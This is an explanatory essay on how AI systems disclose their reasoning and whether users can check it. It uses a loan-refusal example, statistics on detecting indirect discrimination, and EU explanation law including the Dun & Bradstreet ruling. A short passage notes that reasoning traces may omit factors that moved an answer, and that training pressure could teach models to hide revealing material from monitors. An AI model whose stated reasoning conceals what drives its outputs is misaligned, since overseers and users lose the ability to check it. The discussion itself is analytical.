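# Disclosing an AI System's Reasoning and Enabling Users to Check It

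## What AI systems disclose and what checking requires

Disclosure means making an account of how an AI system reaches its outputs available to people outside the company that developed it. The account may be a published formula, a list of reasons for one decision, or the text a chatbot writes before it answers. People who call for disclosure usually hope that seeing how a system works will help others judge whether to trust it. That judgment also requires the ability to check, which is a person's capacity to find out, from what they have and can obtain, whether an output is correct, fair and open to challenge. A system can come with extensive disclosure and still leave its users with very little ability to check it.

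Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications and turns down a woman who has held her job for 14 months. In its letter, the bank explains that it refused her because she has been in her job for less than two years. The explanation is accurate, since she would have got the loan if she had held the job for longer. She can check the 14 months against her contract, but she can't find out from the letter whether the bank applies the two-year rule to everybody, whether people who changed jobs recently repay less often, or whether the rule turns away many more women than men. She therefore can't tell whether the bank treated her fairly.

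### Forms of disclosure

Researchers call most of this "transparency", but they also use the word for many other things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature and lists seven definitions, including telling consumers how a company collects their data and giving other scientists what they need to reproduce a result. The six forms of disclosure below come up often. The examples are invented and all concern the loan.

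| Form | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules or weights | The formula, or the numbers inside the model | "Under two years in current job: subtract 30 points. Refuse below 600." |
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input contributed to the output | "Time in job: −30. Income: +15. Missed payments: 0." |
| Counterfactual explanation | The change in the input that would have changed the output | "With ten more months in your job, you would have received the loan." |
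| Reasoning trace (chain of thought) | The text a language model writes before its final answer | "Income covers the repayments. No missed payments. But only 14 months in the job, and the policy asks for 24. Refuse." |
| Trace summary | A shortened version of that text | "Compared income and job history with the lending policy." |
| System documentation | The system's purpose, data and known limits | "For personal loans up to £20,000. Training data: the bank's loans from 2015 to 2022." |

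Published rules and documentation describe the system as a whole, while the other four concern a single output. Documentation mostly serves other developers. Its standard formats are the model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose and limitations, and the datasheet, which records how a dataset was created and what uses it suits. Mei and colleagues point out that requiring these documents does not ensure that they contain useful information or that readers will understand it.

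Feature attributions estimate how each input affected one prediction, but they are less exact than they look. Developers compute them with techniques such as LIME and SHAP. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (Rozario and Čevora, 2023) describes a "disagreement problem" in which two such techniques, applied to the same model, can rank the inputs differently and even produce opposite results on whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. Developers often respond by picking their favourite method, which means they could also choose one that happens to show no bias. Rozario and Čevora work for a consultancy and draw partly on their own client projects, so their paper is closer to informed opinion than to a controlled study, but their account of the disagreement problem comes from published research.

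A counterfactual explanation avoids some of this because people can produce one by varying the model's inputs and observing its output, without examining its internals. The applicant can also act on the explanation, in this case by waiting ten months.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish a reasoning trace from the form in which people see it. The same reasoning can be presented as running text, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of smaller problems, and the format may affect whether the reader spots a mistake. Most people now get a summary, which adds another layer to the presentation.

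### Who shows the full trace

OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces in September 2024 with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) attributes two motives to the company. OpenAI feared that showing the trace would create pressure to clean it up during training, which would teach the model to leave out revealing material and ruin the trace for monitoring. But an uncleaned trace might contain unsafe material. The other motive was commercial, since a rival can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's written reasoning, a form of distillation.

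DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead showed all users the full reasoning trace of its R1 model. The feature became very popular, and some users found that it helped them verify how the model had reached a conclusion. Anthropic also showed the thinking of its Claude models "in raw form" at first, arguing that seeing it would make the answers easier to understand and check.

Anthropic has since reversed that policy. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, and on the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. Hiding the summary lets the answer start to appear sooner. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for summarizing and does not elaborate. Requests that try to elicit the reasoning in the answer may be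 refused. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer cannot read this copy but sends it back unchanged as the conversation continues.

The other large American developers have arrived at much the same arrangement:

- OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, GPT-6.2 included, and supplies summaries only on request, in some cases after the customer has verified its organization. Its guide mentions distillation in a narrower connection: the service discards stored reasoning when, for instance, a conversation moves to a different organization or a less capable model, as a safeguard against copying.
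- For the Gemini 3 models, Google's *Gemini thinking* offers summaries and suggests that developers analyze them carefully when an answer is not what they expected. By default Google returns only the final output.
- SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, last updated in November 2026, covers Grok 4.7. The full reasoning comes back encrypted, with a readable summary available.

DeepSeek remains the exception, because its V4 models return the chain of thought itself in a field beside the answer, as described in *Thinking Mode*. In one sample, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the trace opens with the model working out that it must first look up tomorrow's date. OpenAI makes a partial exception for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host the models to include the raw trace in the response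 unless the request excludes it, but says its own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Nearly all of this concerns the API, which other companies use to build products on a model. Each of those companies decides what to pass on to its own customers. In Anthropic's consumer app, users can open a "Thinking" section above the answer and read a summary of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* recommends this for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. Sometimes safety systems flag something in the reasoning as a possible risk, and the text stops with a notice that the rest is unavailable.

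That recommendation seems a little generous, because readers of the summary have to rely on a second model to have kept what mattered. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but an outsider who never sees the original cannot confirm this. The Social Science Research Council complained in 2025 that no tools existed to assess how faithful summaries were to full traces. The full trace may also omit factors that influenced the answer, as tests on models have shown. A summary is still somewhat useful because a user can catch a wrong step in it, such as an arithmetic slip or a misread question.

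### Three kinds of user

The loan officer, the applicant and a chatbot user all use AI outputs, but an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another. Mei and colleagues write that different groups need different explanations, and that too little explanation leaves people dissatisfied while too much can overload them and lower their trust.

A decision-maker, such as a loan officer, recruiter or doctor, uses an AI system's output to decide something about someone else. A loan officer needs to know whether to accept the output in a particular case. If an applicant changed jobs within the same company and the system treated the transfer as a job with a new employer, an officer with the file open can notice the mistake, call the applicant and overrule the score. Officers also see many cases, so they can learn where the system tends to go wrong if they find out how the loans turned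 out. The danger for decision-makers is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

The affected person is the person about whom someone else, such as a bank, makes a decision. She knows her own circumstances better than the bank does, so she is often best placed to catch a factual error. But she sees only the decision about her. To judge whether it was fair, she needs to know how the bank treated other people, and to do anything about it, she needs someone who is obliged to listen.

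People who ask a chatbot a question mostly want to know whether the answer is right. They often ask because they don't know the subject, which makes them poor judges of the reply, and there is no loan officer to catch a mistake. Unlike the loan applicant, though, they can rephrase the question, look the matter up elsewhere or drop it.

### Four conditions for checking

What all three need comes down to four conditions.

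1. The stated reasons are faithful, which means that they are the factors that in fact moved the output.
2. The person can understand them.
3. The person has something to compare them with: a known answer, other cases, or group outcome data, meaning decision rates or error rates broken down by group.
4. The person has the time to look and the standing to act on what they find.

The refusal letter meets the first two conditions because its reason is faithful and anyone can understand it. However, a reason can be faithful even when the rule it describes is bad. The letter fails the third condition because it contains nothing about other applicants. Whether it meets the fourth depends largely on whether the bank must reconsider when she complains. The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information" about automated decisions, but scholars have long disagreed about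 what that phrase requires.

Much of the writing on transparency focuses on the first two conditions. Mei and colleagues, for example, want people to be able to decide for themselves whether a system is trustworthy. They ask for explanations that are honest, pitched at the right level, and informative about what the user has seen the system do. The applicant's letter could meet all of these demands and still leave her without any information about the other applicants.

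Some research supports giving comparison and effort equal weight. Lim and colleagues build their study on earlier findings that explanations help only when users can verify the answer, and that users verify only when the effort is low enough. They add that a trace may be accurate and faithful and still make an error hard to locate. For example, a forty-page trace of a tax calculation might contain every step but be too long to check in ten minutes.

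Users can sometimes check an output by comparison alone. Someone who asks a chatbot to multiply two large numbers can check the answer with a calculator and needs no explanation. Rozario and Čevora make a similar point about medicines. Doctors and patients accept many drugs that nobody can fully explain, because trials have shown what the drugs do. They conclude that users would gain more from rigorous testing than from explanations. This argument is persuasive about whether a system works well in general, but it helps the refused applicant much less. A trial may show that the bank's scores are right 95% of the time, but she would also need the reason for her refusal to judge whether she is among the other 5% and on what grounds to object.

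### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law protects certain traits, called protected characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a trait. For example, a bank that takes points off women for being women discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination arises when an organization applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the organization cannot justify it. American lawyers make a roughly similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

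The two-year rule could be a case of indirect discrimination. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the only difference the bank can see between the two groups is how long they have been in their current jobs. Because more of the women have recently returned to work after caring for children, 300 of them have spent less than two years in their jobs, compared with 150 of the men. The bank therefore refuses 30% of the women and 15% of the men. Nobody at the bank considered anyone's sex, and the bank gave the true reason in all 450 refusal letters. The rule may still be justified if people new to their jobs default far more often, but not if they repay as reliably as everyone else.

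Time in the job is a proxy here, an input that is not a protected characteristic but is correlated with one. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity. Because of proxies, a bank does not remove the effect of sex from its decisions just by deleting sex from its application form. But the correlation alone proves little, since income also differs between men and women, and few people would want a lender to ignore income.

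Mei and colleagues suggest that counterfactual explanations would make discrimination obvious if the reason were a protected trait, whereas a poor credit history would show that the decision was reasonably sound and lead the user to trust it. This holds for direct discrimination if the explanation is faithful. It does not hold for indirect discrimination, because the explanation gives the proxy as the reason, and a short time in the job looks as legitimate as a poor credit history. The applicant could also run a paired test, which gives a system two inputs that differ in one attribute to see whether the output changes. But if she resubmitted her form with "male" in place of "female", the output would not change, since the bank also refuses men with 14 months in the job. The disadvantage appears only in the refusal rates for men and women, which the bank can calculate but the applicant cannot.

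## Why a true explanation can leave a user unable to judge

The loan applicant who was refused received a true explanation but still couldn't tell whether the bank had treated her fairly, because the explanation covered only her own case. Philosophers and legal scholars described versions of this problem well before chatbots began writing out their reasoning. They disagree about how serious it is and what people should ask for instead.

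### Information that people can assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures on trust that transparency can make people less honest, because they choose their words more carefully when they know the public will read them. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* quotes her example of employers who write bland, uninformative references for this reason. Nguyen adds that experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If experts must justify everything to outsiders, they may give reasons that merely sound good, or stick to decisions that are easy to defend.

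In *What ought we do?*, an interview for the Holberg Prize, O'Neill said that trustworthiness matters more than trust, and that the difficulty is trusting those who deserve it and distrusting those who don't. People need evidence to do that, and her standard is that information should be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. Assessability is the most demanding of the four. A shopper can find and understand the words "clinically proven" on a bottle of vitamins, but she can't judge them unless she knows who ran the trial and how the people on the placebo did. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld hold explanations of AI advice to a similar standard.

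Assessing something often requires a fair comparison with something else. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, O'Neill (2019) notes that consumer rankings help people place trust only if a representative sample of customers has rated a standardized product. For example, a restaurant's 4.8-star rating means little if most of the reviewers are friends of the owner.

A usable comparison can help people a lot. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants a series of tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Those who saw an accuracy score for each system mostly avoided the poor ones and got better results than those who saw nothing, although the benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the pool.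 Even when participants also saw the quality of each system's data, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. The scores also didn't measure fairness, so they wouldn't have helped anyone notice discrimination.

### Seeing a system and understanding it

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that the case for transparency assumes that observing a system gives people insight, and that this insight lets them govern the system and hold its owners to account. They list ten ways this can go wrong. An organization can release so many records that nobody finds the important one. A company that doesn't fear embarrassment can carry on after the public learns what it does. Even complete code and data show only how a system worked at one moment, and many systems keep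 changing. Transparency also places a heavy burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and work out why it matters.

Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system, at the people, institutions and data around the code, as well as inside it. They offer a conceptual argument and don't measure how often each failure occurs. They also slightly overstate their case in calling a look inside "always insufficient". If a bank published a formula that took points off applicants for being women, readers would know enough to condemn it, though they would still need a court or regulator to stop it. The argument is much stronger when the harm depends on something outside the formula, such as who applies for loans and how their lives differ.

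Other writers focus on the audience. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where its audience can understand and use it. *Transparent to whom* concludes that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. A formula on a bank's website may have no such audience until a journalist or statistician takes an interest. It may then become very useful, even to applicants who never read it.

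### Knowing the rule and knowing whether it is justified

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, most people can't read code even when it is published, and a system may be so large and intricate that even a trained programmer can't follow how it gets from the data to the decision. Publishing the code ends the secrecy, and an expert can read it for people who can't, but neither helps much with a model that has millions of interacting parts.

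Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, build on Burrell's list. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people can't make sense of them. Understanding a model means, at a minimum, being able to work out in one's head what it would do with a given input. They add that even a model people understand in this way can be nonintuitive, meaning that people can't see why its rule should work.

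Hiring provides an example. Employees who install a web browser that didn't come with their computer tend to stay longer in their jobs. An employer could use this to screen applicants and truthfully tell each rejected person, "You use the default browser." Everyone would understand the reason, but hardly anyone could say whether it was a good one. Installing a browser might be a sign of initiative, or the pattern might be a coincidence in one company's data.

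Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually get from "this is the rule" to "this rule is justified" by intuition, often without noticing. Intuition sometimes works very well. In a well-known case, researchers trained a model to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Once this rule was disclosed, any doctor could see that something was wrong. Asthma patients had done better in the hospital's records, but only because they watched their breathing, came in earlier and received faster treatment. A hospital that relied on the model could have sent them home.

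Intuition would have helped less if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor would find that link odd but couldn't dismiss it, since an odd pattern may still be real. People value machine learning partly because it finds patterns they would never have thought of, and intuition is least helpful for judging those patterns.

Intuition can also lead people to accept an explanation too easily. Another model distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow in the background. The error seems easy to explain because wolves live in snowy places, but Selbst and Barocas would have found an explanation that put huskies in the snow just as convincing. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up.

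The justification for a decision may also lie entirely outside the model. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender who uses an accurate prediction of default to find people with few other options and charge them more than their risk warrants. A description of how the model works would not reveal this practice, and nobody needs one to see that it is predatory. Selbst and Barocas want developers to record their goals, the alternatives they considered and how staff use the scores. Such records would help a regulator or a court more than an applicant, and a company that writes its own records can make itself look better in them. Knowing a rule is different from knowing whether it is justified, even when the rule is simple. The difference may matter most for rules that sound sensible, because few people think to question them.

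### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of building a complex model and then adding a simpler one to explain it, because the simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the complex one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the explanation matched the original model perfectly, developers could use the explanation instead.

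Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful categories, such as income or number of missed payments, she finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones. One of her examples uses three rules, based only on age, sex and prior offenses, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. One rule applies to men aged 18 to 20, so any reader can see that sex affects the result and can object to it.

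This argument suits lending better than some other fields. Selbst and Barocas note that credit models mostly use inputs that experts have chosen by hand, such as length of employment, so the inputs at least mean something to a reader. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's dislike of after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but warn that choosing a readable model sometimes means accepting a less accurate one, including in medicine. A patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis. Afroogh and colleagues, like Rozario and Čevora, would rather test a system's results than explain them.

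A readable model's stated reasons are faithful, because the explanation and the model are the same thing. Loan officers can find mistakes in the data, and outsiders can see whether the formula uses a protected characteristic. But nobody can learn from reading the model how many people in each group meet its requirements, or whether those requirements predict repayment. A bank has to look for both in its data.

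### Holding machines to a higher standard than people

A different objection is that people don't explain themselves well either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Loan officers rely on hunches and first impressions. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a well-groomed young person has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. An officer influenced by an applicant's grooming is unlikely to mention it and may not know it. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent respectable reasons afterwards.

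Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, partly because nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis, but they object to demanding that the explanation expose a system's inner workings. When people justify a choice, such as buying a house or granting parole, they usually name the factor that mattered most and defend it in a few sentences. They don't describe what happened in their brains, and it wouldn't help a listener if they did. An AI system's explanation should work at the same level, in terms of reasons and aims.

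The philosopher Scott Hill restates this argument and rejects it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The argument is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and that if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh also reject it in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, saying that some situations call for higher standards for algorithms than for people.

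Zerilli and colleagues seem right that a list of a neural network's internal numbers wouldn't help a loan applicant, and that real machines shouldn't be compared with ideal humans. But their conclusion that AI needs no extra scrutiny doesn't follow, because the comparison could equally show that people need more. A loan officer who says, "You haven't lived at your address long enough," tells the applicant no more about how the bank treats other people than a computer printing the same sentence would. Applying the same standard to both would mean publishing approval rates for loan officers as well as computers.

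Machines also differ from people in ways that affect checking. A regulator with access to a lender's software can run it on 10,000 old applications, then rerun it with one detail changed in each. No loan officer could repeat 10,000 decisions without tiring or remembering the previous answers. But if a bank replaces fifty officers with one program, any bad rule in the program is applied to every applicant, whereas some of the officers might have ignored it.

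A later paper, Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, says that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified, and cites Selbst and Barocas for this. The two sides therefore want explanations for much the same purpose. An example with numbers can show how much a perfect explanation helps an applicant make that assessment.

### A public rule with unequal results

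Suppose a bank publishes its whole lending rule: it approves a loan if the applicant's income is above a set level and they have lived at one address for at least five years. The bank applies this rule correctly every time.

Two groups of people apply. In both, 60% pass the income test. In group A, 70% have lived at one address for five years, compared with 40% in group B, perhaps because more of group B's members rent on short leases. Within each group, people who pass one test are no more or less likely to pass the other, so the bank approves 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of group A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of group B.

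Every refused applicant gets a letter that names each test they failed. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are as follows.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 420 | 240 |
| Refused: address only | 180 | 360 |
| Refused: income only | 280 | 160 |
| Refused: both | 120 | 240 |
| All refusals | 580 | 760 |

Group B's approval rate is 24%, which is 0.57 times group A's rate of 42%. In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. They didn't write it for lending, but it offers a rough comparison. To reach four-fifths here, the bank would have to approve 33.6% of group B.

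This bank approves group A far more often, but none of its refusal letters mentions this. All 1,340 letters give a true and complete explanation of the refusal. The bank also meets the standards of most transparency campaigns, because its rule is public, short and easy to understand. Rudin could hardly ask for a more readable model, and a loan officer could explain it in the few sentences that Zerilli and colleagues have in mind. Some real systems with open rules have also produced unequal outcomes.

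### What one refusal reveals

The bank has just refused a member of group B, who wonders whether it approves her group less often than group A. For simplicity, she considers only two possibilities. Either the bank approves 42% of group A and 24% of group B, or it approves 42% of both.

She can use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each possibility. If the rates are unequal, a member of group B has a 76% chance of being refused. If they are equal, the chance is 58%. The ratio is 0.76 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.3. If she had thought the two possibilities equally likely, she should now put the chance of unequal treatment at about 57%. A refusal raises her estimate only slightly because refusals are common either way.

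She can learn somewhat more from the reason in the letter. If 70% of group B would pass the address test in the equal system, as in group A, then group B's results would match group A's column in the table. Refusals for address alone would fall from 360 to 180 per 1,000, so a letter that gives only this reason has a likelihood ratio of 2, and she should raise her estimate from 50% to 67%. But a neighbor from group B whose letter mentions only income should lower his estimate to 36%, because his ratio is 160 ÷ 280, or 0.57. Both letters are accurate and come from the same bank applying the same rule, yet they move the two neighbors' estimates in opposite directions.

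Even this assumes she knows that the bank approves 42% of group A. If she doesn't, she must also consider a third possibility, that group A moves house as often as group B and the bank approves 24% of both. Her chance of refusal would then be 76%, the same as under the unequal system, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her refusal can't help her tell the two cases apart. The letter can't help either, because each reason would be as common in group B as before. Even letters from every member of group B wouldn't help, because the two cases differ only in what happens to group A.

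Discrimination is comparative. Whether a rule puts group B at a disadvantage depends on at least two rates, and one person's file contains neither. The bank's letters to group B could stay exactly the same while the gap between the groups' rates grew, shrank or vanished because group A's circumstances changed. Direct discrimination is comparative too, but a single paired test might reveal it.

The public rule does help someone who has the right data. A statistician could look up how long members of each group usually stay at one address and find the figures of 70% and 40%. The income test affects both groups equally, so it cancels out, and the ratio of approval rates is 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57. The statistician could calculate this without seeing any of the bank's decisions, but the estimate assumes that the bank's applicants resemble the general population and that the two tests are independent.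 The estimate would be impossible if the rule were secret. Disclosure can therefore make discrimination much easier to find, though usually for a researcher with population data and not for the person the bank refused.

### How many decisions it takes to find a gap

Without population data, somebody has to collect actual decisions from both groups and compare the approval rates. A few decisions won't be enough. If ten people from each group share their results, they might find that the bank approved four from group A and two from group B, but a bank that treats both groups alike could easily produce the same result by chance.

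Statisticians usually plan for two kinds of mistake. A 5% significance level means the test will report a gap 5% of the time when there is none. A power of 80% means the test will detect a gap 80% of the time if it is as large as expected. The required sample size can then be calculated in a few steps.

1. The approval rate in a sample of n decisions varies by chance around the true rate p, with variance p(1 − p) ÷ n.
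2. For the difference between two independent samples, the variances add up. Here that gives (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ n, or 0.426 ÷ n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the measured gap.
3. To be significant at 5%, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
4. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond it. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors.

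Setting 0.18 equal to 2.802 × √(0.426 ÷ n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2.802² × 0.426 ÷ 0.18² ≈ 103.2

The investigator needs about 104 decisions from each group, or 208 in all. A union, a newspaper or a determined group of volunteers could manage that. The sample would be large enough to show that a gap exists but too small to measure it well. The margin of error would be about 12.5 percentage points either way, so a measured gap of 18 points would be consistent with a true gap from about 5 to 31 points.

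Smaller gaps are far harder to find, because the size of the gap is squared at the bottom of the formula. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. Suppose another bank approves 51.85% of one group and 48.15% of the other, a gap of 3.7 points. The sum of the two variance terms is now 0.499, and the calculation becomes:

n = 2.802² × 0.499 ÷ 0.037² ≈ 2,860

The investigator needs about 2,860 decisions from each group, more than 5,700 in all, and few people outside the bank could collect that many. Yet if 100,000 people from the less favored group apply, 3,700 of them miss out on loans they would have received at the other group's approval rate. The bank could detect the gap in an afternoon if it recorded each applicant's group.

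These calculations assume a random sample of decisions, but the decisions that volunteers gather are rarely random. People who were refused a loan are more likely to answer a newspaper's appeal than people who got one. If refused members of group B are especially likely to respond, the survey could show a large gap at a bank that has none. A bigger sample doesn't fix this problem, and O'Neill's warning about consumer rankings applies here too.

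### When a gap is justified

Even complete and accurate approval rates wouldn't settle whether the bank has broken the law. As Selbst and Barocas described American credit law in 2018, a lender whose rule produced a gap in approval rates could defend it as a business necessity. That defense depended on how closely the rule fit what the lender legitimately wanted to predict, and on whether the lender could have done as well in a less discriminatory way. Enforcement has weakened since then, and in April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects. Both questions still matter to anyone who wants to know whether the rule is fair.

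The bank would first have to show that length of residence predicts repayment. Suppose that, among borrowers who pass the income test, 4% of those with five years at one address default, compared with 12% of those who moved more recently. The bank would have a serious reason for its rule, since it would lose much more money without it. If the figures were 5% and 5.5%, the bank would send the same refusal letters, but it would be turning away 360 of every 1,000 applicants from group B, all with sufficient income, for almost no benefit.

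Length of residence could also predict repayment well in group A and hardly at all in group B, a difference the overall figures could hide. People in group A might move often because they have lost jobs or fallen behind on rent, while those in group B might move because landlords won't renew their leases, which has little to do with whether they pay their debts.

Even if the rule predicts repayment, the bank might find a better one, such as accepting either five years at one address or two years of rent paid on time. Suppose 80% of group A and 70% of group B meet this new test, and approved borrowers repay as reliably as before. The bank would then approve 48% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.875. Both groups would get more loans, the gap between them would shrink from 18 points to 6, and the bank would find the original rule hard to defend.

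An applicant who reads the published rule can't work out any of this. She may well accept the rule anyway because it seems reasonable that people who stay in one place are more dependable. Selbst and Barocas warn against trusting that kind of explanation, which sounds equally plausible whether or not the data support it.

The bank itself may not know the answer. Once it adopts the rule, it stops lending to anyone who has spent less than five years at one address, so it gets no new evidence of whether such people would repay. To find out, it would have to examine loans made before the rule or approve a sample of applicants who fail the address test and see whether they repay.

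## What explanation laws require

The bank refused one applicant because she had spent less than five years at one address. She can demand an explanation in both the European Union and the United States, but what the bank must tell her depends on which law she uses. Some rules only require the bank to disclose its reasons, while others require an explanation she can understand. EU data protection law requires the most, because it ties the explanation to her right to contest the decision. None of these laws requires the bank to tell her how often it approves people from other groups.

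### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that affect them significantly and are made by a machine alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

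Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but doesn't create rights by itself.

They also disagreed about decisions that a person formally approves. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a research program, points out that this ruling brought some partly automated decisions under Article 22. A bank can't avoid the rule just by having an officer sign off on whatever the score implies.

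### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically scored her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had already given her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score.

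Winning didn't get her an explanation. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused on the ground that the company had done its duty, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
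- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have checked whether the company had told her the truth.

The information a woman received about her credit, including her score, showed very good standing, but a phone operator had refused her because the credit-scoring company's actual profile showed the opposite. The Vienna court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR lets people verify the explanations they are given. It reasoned that the right to an explanation would otherwise be useless, since any company could hand out false information.

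### What the Court of Justice decided

On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The judges began with the word "meaningful", which varies between the law's official translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses one for "relevant", and the English and German terms can suggest both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

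The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise form that she can easily understand. She must be able to tell which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this requirement. The company also can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation. If CK's address had lowered her score, for example, the company could tell her what she would have scored at another one. She would easily understand that, but one refusal usually has several possible counterfactuals, and the company would choose which to give her. She also couldn't enter a different address into the company's system to check the answer.

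The judges reasoned that people need the explanation so that they can use their rights under Article 22 to give their side and contest the decision. This is a stronger requirement than disclosure alone.

It is less clear that the judgment gives CK a way to check the explanation itself. The Court held that she may see the profile the company made for the phone operator, and that the company must explain any difference between that profile and the result it sent her. This would clear up the contradiction in her case. But she noticed the contradiction only because the company had sent her a good score after a refusal. If it had sent a false explanation that matched the refusal, she would have had no reason to suspect it. The Court required the explanation to be true but gave her no specific way to test it. It mentioned a separate right to verify her personal data, which would help her find a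 wrong date of birth but not a false account of how the company used it.

The emphasis on brevity also has a drawback, because a statistician can do more with a formula than most phone customers can. The Court didn't forbid companies from also sending the formula, but it accepted earlier official guidance that they don't necessarily have to. An expert CK consults could therefore receive only the same few sentences she does.

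### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would expose a business secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

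The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, including the list of scores that the expert wanted. The Court of Justice didn't say that CK was entitled to this list, which was the closest thing in the case to a comparison with other customers. The expert wanted it to check the arithmetic, and no one could have used it to check for discrimination without knowing each person's sex or ethnicity.

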